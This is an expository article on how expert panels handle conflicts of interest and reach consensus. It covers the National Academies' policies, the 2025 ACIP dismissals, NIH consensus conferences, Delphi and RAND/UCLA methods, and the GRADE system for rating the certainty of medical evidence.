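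A sharper dispute followed the Academies' 2016 report on genetically engineered crops, which found no link between the crops and environmental or safety problems. The report stated that the committee had identified no conflicts among its 20 members. Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, found that six of them had financial conflicts. Five had research funding from companies with an interest in the subject, and five held relevant patents or patent applications. They argued that five of the six appeared to have conflicts even under the Academies' own definition. They found no member with comparable ties to a business that would gain from restricting the crops.

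Krimsky and Schwab also described an institutional conflict. Monsanto, DuPont and Dow, three leading companies in the field, had each given the Academies up to $5 million, and the report did not mention these donations. Schwab worked for an advocacy group, Food & Water Watch, but readers can check the patents and grants that the analysis lists.

The Academies first replied that the analysis unfairly rejected their "tested and trusted" policies and used stricter measures than theirs. They also pointed to their extensive peer review. By their count, 14 of about 5,500 panel experts in 2016 had a relevant conflict, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. That is roughly 0.3%, compared with CSPI's 18%. Much of the gap must come from different definitions of a conflict, so any single percentage is a poor guide to the committees' independence.

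Within about a month, in April 2017, the Academies agreed that their reports, and not only their website, would name members with conflicts, and that the same disclosure rules would apply to their staff. Taylor reported in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that they were also reconsidering the financial threshold and whether to count past relationships.

A new Academies policy in 2021 required committee members to disclose relationships from the previous five years, but only current interests could disqualify them. It exempted any financial asset worth less than $15,000, although Krimsky and Schwab had urged the Academies to abolish the earlier $10,000 threshold. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, considered these rules too weak. In a letter to the Academies, POGO cited a committee that had advised Congress not to make drug companies repay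 the cost of medicine wasted because vials were too large. Seven of the committee's 14 members had current or past industry ties that its report did not mention, and two more had conflicts that the Academies had disclosed as unavoidable. One of the seven was a paid expert witness for Merck at the time. The committee reported before the new policy took effect, so the case is better evidence of why critics wanted reform than of how the 2021 rules work.

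### Whether exclusion removes too much expertise

Alan Schatzberg, who edited the DSM-5-TR section on movement disorders caused by medication, told The Transmitter that it would be "hard, if not impossible" to make the revisions without experts who had industry ties. Krimsky and Schwab's findings give this some support. The six members they identified supplied all of the crops committee's expertise in plant biotechnology, molecular biology, plant breeding, weed science and food science. Removing them would have left the committee unable to answer much of its question.

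But a committee that loses one plant breeder to a conflict of interest can look for another. Of the 92 American physicians who worked on DSM-5-TR, 37 had no recorded industry payments in the years examined, so psychiatrists without recent ties do exist. It is less clear whether each specialty has enough of them, and an organisation can find out only by searching. Cosgrove and Krimsky proposed that the DSM exclude people with conflicts from its panels by default. If nobody else had the necessary knowledge, those with conflicts could advise a panel but not decide what it wrote.

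That compromise keeps most of the expertise, since a specialist can explain a trial's flaws without having a vote. But it has the same weakness as the NIH's juries of outsiders, who relied on specialists to explain the evidence. A strict ban on personal fees loses less knowledge than a strict ban on research funding, because doctors who run company-funded trials learn things about a drug that others don't know, while they learn very little from giving paid promotional talks.

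### The dismissal of US vaccine advisers

In June 2025 the US Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the government on who should receive which vaccines. He said that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and that only replacing every member would restore public confidence. He named replacements within days.

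The members' declared ties did not support Kennedy's decision to remove them all. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues, writing in the medical journal JAMA that August, found that reported conflicts on the committee had fallen steeply since 2000 and were uncommon by 2024. Some members may have had undeclared ties, but an ordinary conflict rule removes a person because of a specific tie, and Kennedy also removed members who had declared none.

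In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every baby at birth. According to Techdirt, a blog strongly critical of Kennedy, the government changed the childhood vaccination schedule the following month to resemble Denmark's, with no sign that the committee had asked for it. The American Public Health Association and its partners challenged both the schedule and the reconstituted committee in court, as the association describes in *APHA lawsuit against Trump administration vaccine schedule, reconstituted ACIP gains steam*.

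In March 2026 a federal district court put the changes on hold. According to Techdirt, it did so because Kennedy had not followed administrative procedure law when he revised the schedule or formed the new committee. The court therefore did not rule on whether the dismissed members had been biased. The government appealed in May, as Techdirt reported in *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026). In about June, CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum* that the committee still had too few members to hold a valid vote.

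## Medical consensus conferences, panel votes and systematic reviews

NIH dealt with conflicts of interest at its consensus conferences by having specialists testify in public and a panel of outsiders write the statement. Baratz explains in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program* (1990) that some earlier panels had equal numbers of advocates for each side, but their discussions tended to break down into unproductive argument.

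### An NIH conference from start to finish

Planning a conference usually took 12 to 15 months. NIH staff, outside experts and the future panel chair wrote four to six questions and nominated the speakers and panellists. The questions typically covered how well a treatment worked, its risks, who should receive it and what to study next. Staff searched the literature to check that no proposed panellist had published a position on the topic. In the program's last years, according to NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program*, a panel had 12 to 16 unpaid members, including doctors, statisticians, people from fields such as law or ethics, and representatives of the public.

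The planners could narrow a conference by leaving out a question. For a conference on Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous childhood illness, they left out whether aspirin was connected with it, because they thought this could not yet be answered scientifically. Members of the audience and some panellists objected, so the panel added a brief section on aspirin. Within a year, another federal health agency issued a fairly definitive statement on the subject.

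Baratz describes how panels usually prepared for a conference in the late 1980s. Panellists received the results of a literature search about three months ahead and summaries of the talks at least a month ahead. The chair assigned each question to a small group, which outlined an answer. The panel met the day before the conference to discuss these outlines.

On the first morning, an NIH official gave the panel its instructions and the talks began. Each speaker had 15 to 30 minutes. For every hour of talks there was about half an hour of discussion, in which panellists, other speakers and audience members could question the evidence. Audiences ranged from 200 to 1,100 people. The panel started drafting when the first day's talks ended.

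The talks finished around the middle of the second day, and the panel went into closed session. NIH staff stayed to check statistics and make sure the panel did not address recommendations to particular people or agencies. The members worked until they agreed on a text, sometimes into the early hours.

On the third morning, the chair read the draft aloud to the speakers and the public, who could suggest changes. The panel considered these privately, then presented its conclusions at a press conference that afternoon. Members had about two more weeks to request corrections, which were mostly stylistic.

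The public reading gave the panel's draft something like a very fast peer review. Around 300 people attended the 2002 conference on hepatitis C, a viral liver disease. According to *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public*, a philosophical article on the program, audience members spoke more than 50 times after hearing the draft. They disputed estimates of how many people had the disease, pointed out missing studies and asked about doses for particular patients. Many of the speakers were academics, and only one evidently spoke for patients.

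### The effect on doctors

NIH wanted the conferences to change how doctors treated patients. RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether they did. *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment* (Kanouse, Brook and colleagues, 1989) reports the full evaluation. For part of the evaluation, researchers read the medical records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington State. They compared the patients' care with the recommendations of four panels, two on aspects of breast cancer care, one on caesarean birth and one on heart bypass surgery.

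For four of the recommendations, Sox's *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns* gives the percentage of cases in which doctors did what the panel advised.

| Recommendation | Year starting 24 months before | Year starting 12 months before | Year starting 9 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the breast and nearby lymph nodes in early breast cancer | 74 | 79 | 84 |
| Test breast tumours for oestrogen receptors | 54 | 78 | 86 |
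| Let low-risk women try a vaginal birth after a caesarean | 6 | 11 | 29 |
| X-ray the heart's arteries at the first admission for unstable angina | 14 | 29 | 24 |

Only receptor testing was significantly more common after the conference than in the whole period before it, and its biggest rise came before the panel met. Vaginal births after a caesarean also increased, but the researchers could not separate the conference's effect from the existing trend. Across all the recommendations measured, care moved in the recommended direction, but more slowly after the conferences than before. In the final year, doctors followed 6 of 11 recommendations in fewer than half of cases.

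These results make a large, quick effect unlikely. They do not rule out a slower one, since the researchers followed care for only about two years in a single state. Published research in general has also had little measurable effect on doctors. Sox describes Harvey Fineberg's analysis of 28 studies on whether clinical trials had changed practice. Only ten were good enough to use, and only two of those contained strong evidence that a published result had done so.

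Showing that a conference succeeded is just as hard. In 1990 an NIH panel preferred breast-conserving surgery to removing the whole breast for most women with early breast cancer. *Breast conservation, mastectomy and axillary surgery in New South Wales women* notes that many people credit trials in the 1980s, and the consensus statements that followed, with making this surgery more common. But doctors could also read the trials, so nobody can say how much the statements added.

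The RAND researchers thought the caesarean conference had reached doctors better than most other conferences because it addressed something doctors already saw as a problem. They advised NIH to find out what doctors were doing before it chose a topic. A conference can change little if most doctors already follow the advice it is likely to give.

### The Institute of Medicine's critique

In November 1989 a committee of the Institute of Medicine met for an evening and a day to review the program at NIH's request. By then, according to the National Academies' *Consensus Development at the NIH* (1990), critics had complained of biased selection, recommendations without evidence, exhausting night sessions and discussions dominated by a vocal few. Only two statements had included a minority opinion.

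The National Academies' *Recommendations for Program Function* recommends that each panel define "consensus" before starting and publish the definition along with the level of agreement it reached. The choice of rule can determine whether a recommendation passes. If 75% of a panel supports a recommendation and the other 25% strongly opposes it, the recommendation passes under a rule that requires 70% support, but fails under one that lets strong opposition from 20% block it.

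The panels' use of evidence was another weakness. The committee asked NIH to have someone grade the studies by quality and, where possible, pool them in a meta-analysis before the panel met. Baratz gives the example of a 1985 panel that favoured chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery. When Levitt and colleagues later examined five papers the panel had used, they found problems in the statistics or in how researchers had run the trials, although the treatment might still have worked. Panellists listening to a series of talks were unlikely to notice such problems.

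The committee suggested a professional facilitator and a member assigned to argue against the emerging view, to keep one or two people from dominating. It could not agree whether the panel chair should also help plan the conference, but most members thought the chair's understanding of the topic outweighed the risk of giving one person too much control.

The committee opposed writing a draft statement before the conference, because the panel might then seem to have prejudged the evidence. A 1982 evaluation had recommended writing one, to relieve the pressure on the last night. NIH's child health institute already gave its panels more time. They first met 12 to 18 months before the conference, wrote a full report on the literature and sent it out for comment. A panel that does this may become attached to its first opinion, but the method seems safer than settling the text after midnight, because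 critics have months to find the mistakes.

The National Academies' *Recommendations for Program Structure* explains that the committee also wanted NIH to consider costs and ethics, even if that meant it could afford fewer conferences. One study of 12 conferences had found that only 5 of their 84 questions concerned economics, law or ethics.

### Whether the conferences settled anything

Miriam Solomon's objection was more basic than the Institute's. She argued that researchers had usually agreed before a conference began. If she was right, the panel mainly lent authority to their conclusion. Fins (2016), reviewing her book *Making Medical Knowledge*, quotes her description of the conferences as "epistemic rituals" that gave research results a "stamp of epistemic approval", or official recognition as knowledge.

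One of Solomon's examples is a 1994 conference on peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine). The panel recommended antibiotics for patients infected with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Large trials had already supported the treatment, and she argued that leading researchers had accepted it. John Ferguson, who directed the program for many years, wrote in 1993 that organisers often knew the likely result beforehand and used the conference to inform doctors.

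The panel went further than the trials, however, advising against antibiotics for infected people who had no ulcer and asking for more research on a possible link with stomach cancer. *Questions médicales controversées* takes a middle position on the hepatitis C conference, another of Solomon's examples: the panel's statement contained nothing new to the scientific literature, but it included points that earlier official advice had overlooked.

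A 1983 conference on liver transplants shows why people might want a panel's authority. In 1980 NIH staff had described the operation as still largely experimental, but Congress and the press pushed for a conference after stories about children who needed transplants. Insurers were unlikely to pay for an experimental procedure, so a great deal of money depended on whether the panel called it a therapy. The panel did, though the conference barely discussed payment. Markle and Chubin (1987) concluded in *Consensus Development in Biomedicine* that the NIH consensus program contained controversies rather than resolving them.

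Solomon's argument is strongest where good trials already agreed. Even there, the conferences could still be useful, because a doctor outside the field may not know that specialists have agreed. *Between Bench and Bedside* (2018), a history of the program, describes NIH administrators trying to bring new knowledge to doctors without seeming to regulate them. A statement from an independent panel suited that purpose well.

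NIH closed its consensus conference program in 2013 because others were doing the same work, and replaced it with Pathways to Prevention, which looks for gaps in research. The panels' role had also become less clear because, from the late 1990s, staff gave them systematic reviews of the evidence. Solomon asked what a panel still had to decide once it had such a review.

### Structured ways to reach agreement

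A panel can limit the influence of its loudest members by using a set procedure to collect their judgments. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method for this purpose in the 1950s. A coordinator sends each expert the same questions, and the experts answer separately. The coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their answers. They repeat this until the answers stop changing much or they have completed the planned number of rounds.

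Anonymity lets junior members disagree with famous ones, who can change their own minds without embarrassment. But the experts cannot easily question one another, and some may move their answers towards the middle just because others answered that way. The method also cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If all the experts overestimate a drug's benefit because they have read the same flawed trial, their median estimate will be too high.

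In the nominal group technique, members meet in person and begin by silently writing down their own ideas. A facilitator then goes round the room taking one idea from each person until the lists run out, and the group discusses the ideas to make sure everyone understands them. Finally, the members rank or rate the ideas privately. Collecting ideas this way gives quieter people a turn before the discussion has settled on a favourite, but the technique only works for a group small enough to meet.

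RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which combines private ratings with a meeting. Nine panellists usually read a review of the evidence and then rate a procedure for many specific kinds of patient, without considering cost. A rating of 1 means that the expected harms greatly exceed the benefits, and 9 means the reverse. The panellists then meet to see how the ratings were spread, discuss the differences and rate every case again, but they don't have to agree.

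The median, which is the fifth of the nine ratings when they are put in order, determines the result unless the panel is split. A procedure is "appropriate" if the median is 7 to 9, "uncertain" if it is 4 to 6, and "inappropriate" if it is 1 to 3. Under the standard rule for nine members, the panel is split if at least three rate the procedure from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. A split panel makes the result "uncertain", whatever the median.

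Suppose that two panels rate the same operation:

| Panel | Ratings | Median | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 7–9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 1 | 7 | Appropriate |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Uncertain |

Three members of Panel B believe the operation does more harm than good, although a reader who saw only the medians would think that the panels agreed. The rule detects this split, but it depends on a sharp cutoff. If the member who gave a 3 had given a 4, the result would have been "appropriate", even though the panel's views would hardly have changed.

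### The problem with voting claim by claim

Panels often divide a question into parts, as the NIH panels did when they gave each question to a different small group. Voting on each part and then combining the results can produce a statement that contradicts itself.

Suppose that three panellists agree to recommend a drug only if it works and is also safe enough. They then vote on each point:

| Panellist | Does it work? | Is it safe enough? | Recommend it? |
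|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each panelist's answers are consistent, but different majorities hold that the drug works, that it is safe enough, and that doctors should not use it. No panelist holds all three views.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting rule can accept every consistent combination of individual views, give all members equal influence, treat every claim in the same way and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A panel therefore cannot remove the problem by changing its voting rule without giving up at least one of these conditions.

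The panel could vote only on whether the drug works and whether it is safe, and let the recommendation follow from those votes. It would then recommend a drug that two of its three members oppose. Or it could vote only on the recommendation. It would then reject the drug, but could not publish a reason that most members accept. For a panel that has to explain itself, voting on the reasons seems better, because readers can check them. Discussion may also remove the contradiction, for example if Ben shows Carla a safety problem she had missed and she changes her answer.

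### How experts compare with pooled trials

Antman and colleagues (1992) tested expert advice on heart attack treatments in *A Comparison of Results of Meta-analyses of Randomized Control Trials and Recommendations of Clinical Experts*. For each treatment, they added trials to a meta-analysis one at a time, in order of publication, to see when the combined evidence became convincing. They then checked what textbooks and review articles were recommending at the time.

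By the early 1970s, the pooled trials already showed that clot-dissolving drugs reduced deaths. In a companion paper, Lau and colleagues (1992) reported that by 1973, eight trials of one such drug, streptokinase, with 2,432 patients had shown that it lowered the odds of death by about a quarter. Another 25 trials with more than 34,000 patients made the estimate more precise but hardly changed it. Few textbooks and review articles recommended clot-dissolving drugs for routine use until the second half of the 1980s, more than a decade later. Many also kept recommending lidocaine to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, even though the pooled trials did not show that it saved lives.

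People probably died because of the delay, but the experts' caution was easier to defend at the time than it is now. Hardly anyone in medicine was pooling trials in 1973, and the individual trials were small and appeared to conflict. Pooling small trials can also mislead. By the early 1990s, a meta-analysis of small trials suggested that magnesium greatly reduced deaths after a heart attack, but a later trial of more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. Antman and colleagues also studied individual authors rather than panels, so their results show that experts can fall behind the evidence but don't show that a panel would have.

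Yao and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing panels in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, published in the BMJ. They examined guidelines from American heart and cancer organisations that labelled some recommendations as based on consensus and others as based on evidence, and counted how often a panel made a strong recommendation when the evidence was weak. The odds were about twice as high for consensus recommendations as for evidence-based ones in the heart guidelines, and about three times as high in the cancer guidelines. The gap was wider when they counted only the cases they thought had no good justification.

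This is fairly good evidence that panels become overconfident when they rely on consensus. Yao and colleagues measured whether panels followed the principles of evidence-based medicine, so their study does not show whether the advice was wrong or patients did worse. The two kinds of recommendation also tended to concern different questions. Panels turn to consensus when they have few studies, and some of those questions may be urgent enough to need a firm answer.

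### Splitting the work between reviewers and panels

Systematic reviews also require judgment. The Institute of Medicine committee pointed out that the results of a meta-analysis can change with how thoroughly the analysts search and how they decide which studies to combine. Reviewers may also miss trials that went unpublished because the results were disappointing. Some treatments have few trials or none. An evidence scale the committee suggested gives credit for dramatic results even without a control group, such as patients' recoveries when doctors introduced penicillin in the 1940s. Most treatments have smaller effects, so weak evidence leaves more room for disagreement.

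In *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, Stegenga (2014) proposed that a conference that combines evidence should consider everything available and bring people's assessments closer together. A review team is better suited to considering all the evidence, because it has months to search and follows rules that others can check. Bringing assessments closer together is a better task for a panel, whose members can question each other about what the studies mean.

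NIH had adopted this division by the program's final years. A research centre under contract to another federal agency wrote a systematic review, which the panel received about six weeks before the conference. Three of the roughly 21 speakers presented the review, and the other 18 were specialists, who often had strong opinions. In its statement on hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease, NIH (2008) listed the review first among the panel's sources, followed by the talks, the audience's comments and the panel's private discussion.

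Many guideline panels now follow a similar process. The panel or its sponsor decides which treatments, patients and outcomes matter. Specialists in research methods find the studies, check their quality and pool the results where they can. The panel then decides how far to trust the results, whether they apply to ordinary patients and whether the benefits justify the harms. This process makes it harder for a member to win an argument by citing one favourable paper. It does not help much if the panel chose the wrong outcome, because the reviewers will have looked for evidence about that outcome.

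These remaining decisions partly answer Solomon's question about what a panel has left to do. A review may show that a drug prevents one stroke for every 100 people who take it and causes serious bleeding in one of every 200, but somebody still has to decide whether to recommend the drug.

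## How GRADE rates the certainty of medical evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) separates judging how far to trust the evidence from deciding what to recommend. A panel, or the reviewers working for it, first rates the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. The panel then decides what to recommend and how strongly.

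An informal group of researchers began developing GRADE in 2000, partly because medical organisations were using so many grading systems that readers got confused. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* The group defines certainty as how sure one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a particular threshold, or in a particular range. A rating therefore applies to a specific claim, such as "this drug prevents at least 10 deaths per 1,000 patients", rather than to a drug or a study as a whole.

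### The procedure

1. Frame the question by naming the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes, as Guyatt and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 1*, explain in detail.
2. Choose the outcomes that matter to patients, including harms.
3. Find the studies through a systematic review and, where possible, pool the results for each outcome.
4. Start each outcome at high certainty if the evidence comes from randomised trials, and usually at low if it comes from observational studies.
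5. Rate down for any of five problems, by one level or, if the problem is very serious, by two.
6. Consider rating observational evidence up for any of three strengths.
7. Report the size of the effect, the final rating and the reasons for it.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so the groups should differ only in the treatment they receive. In an observational study, patients and doctors choose the treatment, and the patients who receive it may be healthier or richer than those who don't. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

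The low starting point has exceptions. In *Core GRADE 4* (2025), Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Within 30 days, 0.85 per 1,000 went to hospital with a perforated bowel. Perforation almost never happens spontaneously, so the study gives high-certainty evidence that colonoscopy can cause it, even without a control group.

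### Five reasons to rate down

**Risk of bias** means that flaws in how studies were run may have distorted their results. For example, patients may have known which treatment they were getting, or many may have dropped out. Guyatt and colleagues advise rating down the certainty when flawed trials carry most of the weight in the pooled estimate, and suggest 55% or 65% as a cutoff. If the better trials supply enough evidence, reviewers compare their results with those of the flawed trials. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, patients given steroids left hospital an estimated 4.4 days earlier in the flawed trials and one day earlier in the better ones. The reviewers used only the better trials and did not rate down the certainty.

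**Inconsistency** means that the studies' results differ by more than chance would explain, and reviewers can't find a convincing reason, such as different doses. If some studies find large benefits and others find clear harms, the average may not describe any group of patients.

**Indirectness** arises when the studies address a slightly different question from the panel's. They may have enrolled younger patients than the panel cares about, or measured blood pressure when the panel wants to know about strokes.

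**Imprecision** concerns chance. Reviewers check whether the confidence interval crosses a threshold, either no effect or the "minimal important difference", the smallest change that patients would consider important. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives another example from pneumonia, where steroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients (confidence interval 6 to 52). If a panel sets the threshold at 5 deaths per 1,000, the whole interval lies above it and the panel does not rate down. If the panel sets it at 10, the interval includes benefits too small to matter, so the panel rates down. Very large effects in small trials need extra caution, as with magnesium for heart attacks.

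**Publication bias** means that studies with disappointing results are missing from the published evidence. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive. Reviewers can seldom see the missing trials, so they often have to infer that they exist from signs such as the published studies all being small and company-funded.

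### Three reasons to rate up

Reviewers can raise the rating of observational evidence by one level if the treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two if it changes the risk at least fivefold. Modelling suggests that hidden differences between patients seldom produce effects that large. Guyatt and colleagues would raise the rating by one level for the evidence linking sleeping position to sudden infant death, because the odds were about 4.5 times as high among babies who slept on their fronts as among those who slept on their backs.

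A dose-response pattern, in which more of the treatment produces more of the effect, can also justify rating up, but it can mislead. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the real cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

The last reason applies when any remaining confounding would probably have hidden the effect. If doctors gave a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients still did better than the rest, the drug may be more effective than the study suggests.

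### A worked example

Suppose that reviewers pool several randomised trials of a drug to prevent strokes. Without it, 100 of every 1,000 patients have a stroke within five years. The pooled risk ratio is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.02. Multiplying the baseline risk by each figure gives the absolute effect:

| | Risk ratio | Strokes per 1,000 treated patients | Difference from no treatment |
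|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.75 | 75 | 25 fewer |
| Lower end of interval | 0.55 | 55 | 45 fewer |
| Upper end of interval | 1.02 | 102 | 2 more |

The evidence starts at high certainty because it comes from randomised trials. The panel has decided that 10 strokes per 1,000 is the smallest important difference. The best estimate of the benefit is well above that, but the confidence interval also includes trivial benefits and a slight harm of two extra strokes per 1,000, so the reviewers rate the evidence down once for imprecision, to moderate. They don't rate it down twice, because a harm that small is not important by the panel's standard.

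The reviewers then find that most of the weight comes from trials in which the doctors diagnosing strokes knew who had taken the drug. They lower the certainty rating one level, to low, for risk of bias. The standard wording for low certainty is that the drug "may" reduce strokes.

The rating depends on the baseline risk as well as the ratio. Among patients with a stroke risk of 20 per 1,000, the same ratio means 5 fewer strokes per 1,000, with an interval from 9 fewer to 0.4 more. Every value in that interval is smaller than the panel's threshold of 10. The reviewers would no longer rate down for imprecision, but they would be rating their certainty that the drug makes little or no important difference.

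Applying GRADE takes more judgment than it appears to. Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada, one of GRADE's main developers, answers users' questions on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page. One reader asked about a risk ratio of 0.88 with an interval of 0.75 to 1.13. Guyatt was inclined to rate down twice for imprecision, because the interval included a possible 13% increase in deaths, which would be a substantial harm. But if another problem had already lowered the rating, he might rate down only once, to avoid a final rating of "very low" when "low" seemed right overall. He told another reader that ratings should reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts", meaning their informed overall impressions.

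This is sensible advice for avoiding silly results. But raters who adjust the steps to fit their overall impression are using them to explain their judgment rather than test it.

### From certainty to a recommendation

A panel makes a strong recommendation when a treatment's good consequences clearly outweigh the bad ones, and a conditional (or "weak") recommendation when the balance is less clear. In *Core GRADE 7* (2025), Guyatt and colleagues say that for an individual patient, this judgment should depend on benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and fairness matter most when a panel makes recommendations for a whole population.

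Suppose the stroke drug also causes 15 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients. Someone who has watched a parent live with a severe stroke may accept that risk more readily than someone who has nearly died of a bleed. When a recommendation is conditional, doctors should expect such differences and discuss them with patients. If the drug is expensive and needs monthly blood tests, a health service with few laboratories might reasonably decide against it even though many patients would want it.

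The strength of a recommendation doesn't always match the certainty of the evidence behind it. *Strong Public Health Recommendations from Weak Evidence?* describes a panel on meningococcal disease, a dangerous bacterial infection. The panel made one strong recommendation based on very low-quality evidence and two weak ones based on moderate-quality evidence.

GRADE's developers generally discourage strong recommendations when certainty is low or very low, but they accept them in five situations:

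| What the evidence shows | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|
| Weak evidence that a treatment helps in a life-threatening situation | For the treatment |
| Weak evidence of benefit, but good evidence of harm or very high cost | Against the treatment |
| Weak evidence that two treatments work equally well, but good evidence that one is less harmful | For the less harmful one |
| Good evidence that two treatments work equally well, and weak evidence that one is harmful | Against the possibly harmful one |
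| Good evidence of a modest benefit, and weak evidence of a possible catastrophe | Against the treatment |

*Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted* gives the example of a patient taking the anti-clotting drug warfarin who starts bleeding inside the skull. Doctors should give plasma or vitamin K to restore clotting without waiting for better trials. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline software, explains that in each paradigmatic situation, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence showed it was wrong.

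### How often panels break the rule

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted GRADE in 2007. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined the guidelines WHO issued over the next six years and found 456 graded recommendations. WHO panels made 289 of them strong, and 160 of those (55%) rested on evidence of low or very low certainty.

Alexander, Brito and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, then sorted the 160:

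| Judgment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted one of the five situations | 25 | 16% |
| Panel had rated the evidence too low | 33 | 21% |
| Good practice statement | 29 | 18% |
| Should have been conditional | 73 | 46% |

Of the 160 recommendations, 135 fell outside the permitted situations. Not all 135 were overconfident, since some panels had underrated good evidence and others had stated ordinary good practice, which does not need a grade. The real problem is the 73 that should have been conditional, about a quarter of all the strong recommendations.

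Panel members interviewed for *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016) gave several reasons for making strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence. Some were sure the treatment worked. Others mentioned politics or feared that people would ignore conditional advice. That fear has some basis, since research cited in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, a study of eight Irish national guidelines, shows that countries adopt WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. But when a panel uses "strong" to get attention, readers lose their only quick way to tell firm advice from tentative advice.

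The Irish panels had an even higher share of strong recommendations on weak evidence, at 64%. Most of these fitted one of the five situations, although no panel said so in its guideline. In another sample of guidelines that used GRADE, *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* judged 91 of 104 such recommendations appropriate. These results are far above WHO's 16%. Practice may have improved, but different assessors may also have interpreted the five situations more generously. This would be much easier to check if panels named the situation they were relying on.

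### Whether raters agree

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then using GRADE. The reliability of two raters, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members.

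That is a large improvement, but the raters had just done two training exercises and many had helped to develop GRADE, so reviewers elsewhere may agree less. The low starting figures show how poorly even these experts agreed when they relied on impressions. Asking pairs of raters to settle on a joint rating did not improve reliability further.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from choices that GRADE leaves open. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues compare three reviews that used different rules for calling a study flawed. One required a single serious problem, a review of red meat required two out of seven, and a review of antipsychotic drugs required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two problems reasonable and a higher one questionable, but doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number. *When probiotics guidelines differ* points out that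 panels can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence because they disagree about whether a small effect matters. GRADE makes it easier to find the source of such disagreements if the panels recorded their reasons.

### Whether high ratings hold up

Two raters can agree and both be wrong, so a better test of the ratings is whether highly rated estimates change less as new trials appear. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, began with large bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high. They treated the final estimates as the best available guide to the truth, then went back to the earlier trials alone, which gave them 160 smaller bodies of evidence to grade.

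Two researchers graded each body of evidence, with moderate agreement (0.56). They rated 17 high, 68 moderate, 51 low and 24 insufficient, which corresponds to GRADE's "very low". GRADE's levels don't have official probabilities, unlike the IPCC's likelihood terms, so the researchers used a survey of how stable people expected evidence at each level to be.

Estimates rated moderate changed about as often as people expected. Those rated high changed more often than expected, and those rated low or insufficient changed much less often. The researchers also calculated how well the grades separated stable estimates from unstable ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on the definition of stable.

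This is a poor result for a method meant to show how far to trust an estimate, but it does not mean the ratings are worthless. The researchers used a US health agency's version of GRADE, and only 17 bodies of evidence had the top grade. They also studied only questions that eventually produced high-certainty evidence. Weak early evidence on those questions may have been unusually sound. The sample excluded treatments that never got good trials, where early estimates could be furthest from the truth. A low rating is probably a reason to expect uncertainty, but a weak basis for predicting that the estimate will change.

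### Does GRADE undervalue observational evidence?

Many nutrition researchers think GRADE rates observational evidence too low. Researchers cannot assign thousands of people to eat steak or lentils for 30 years, so most evidence on diet and disease is observational, and GRADE initially rates it as low certainty. In 2019 a panel called NutriRECS applied GRADE to red and processed meat, rated the evidence of harm as low or very low certainty, and made a weak recommendation that adults keep eating as much of both as they already did. Critics argued that using a method built for drug trials had led the panel to recommend no change despite decades of fairly consistent research.

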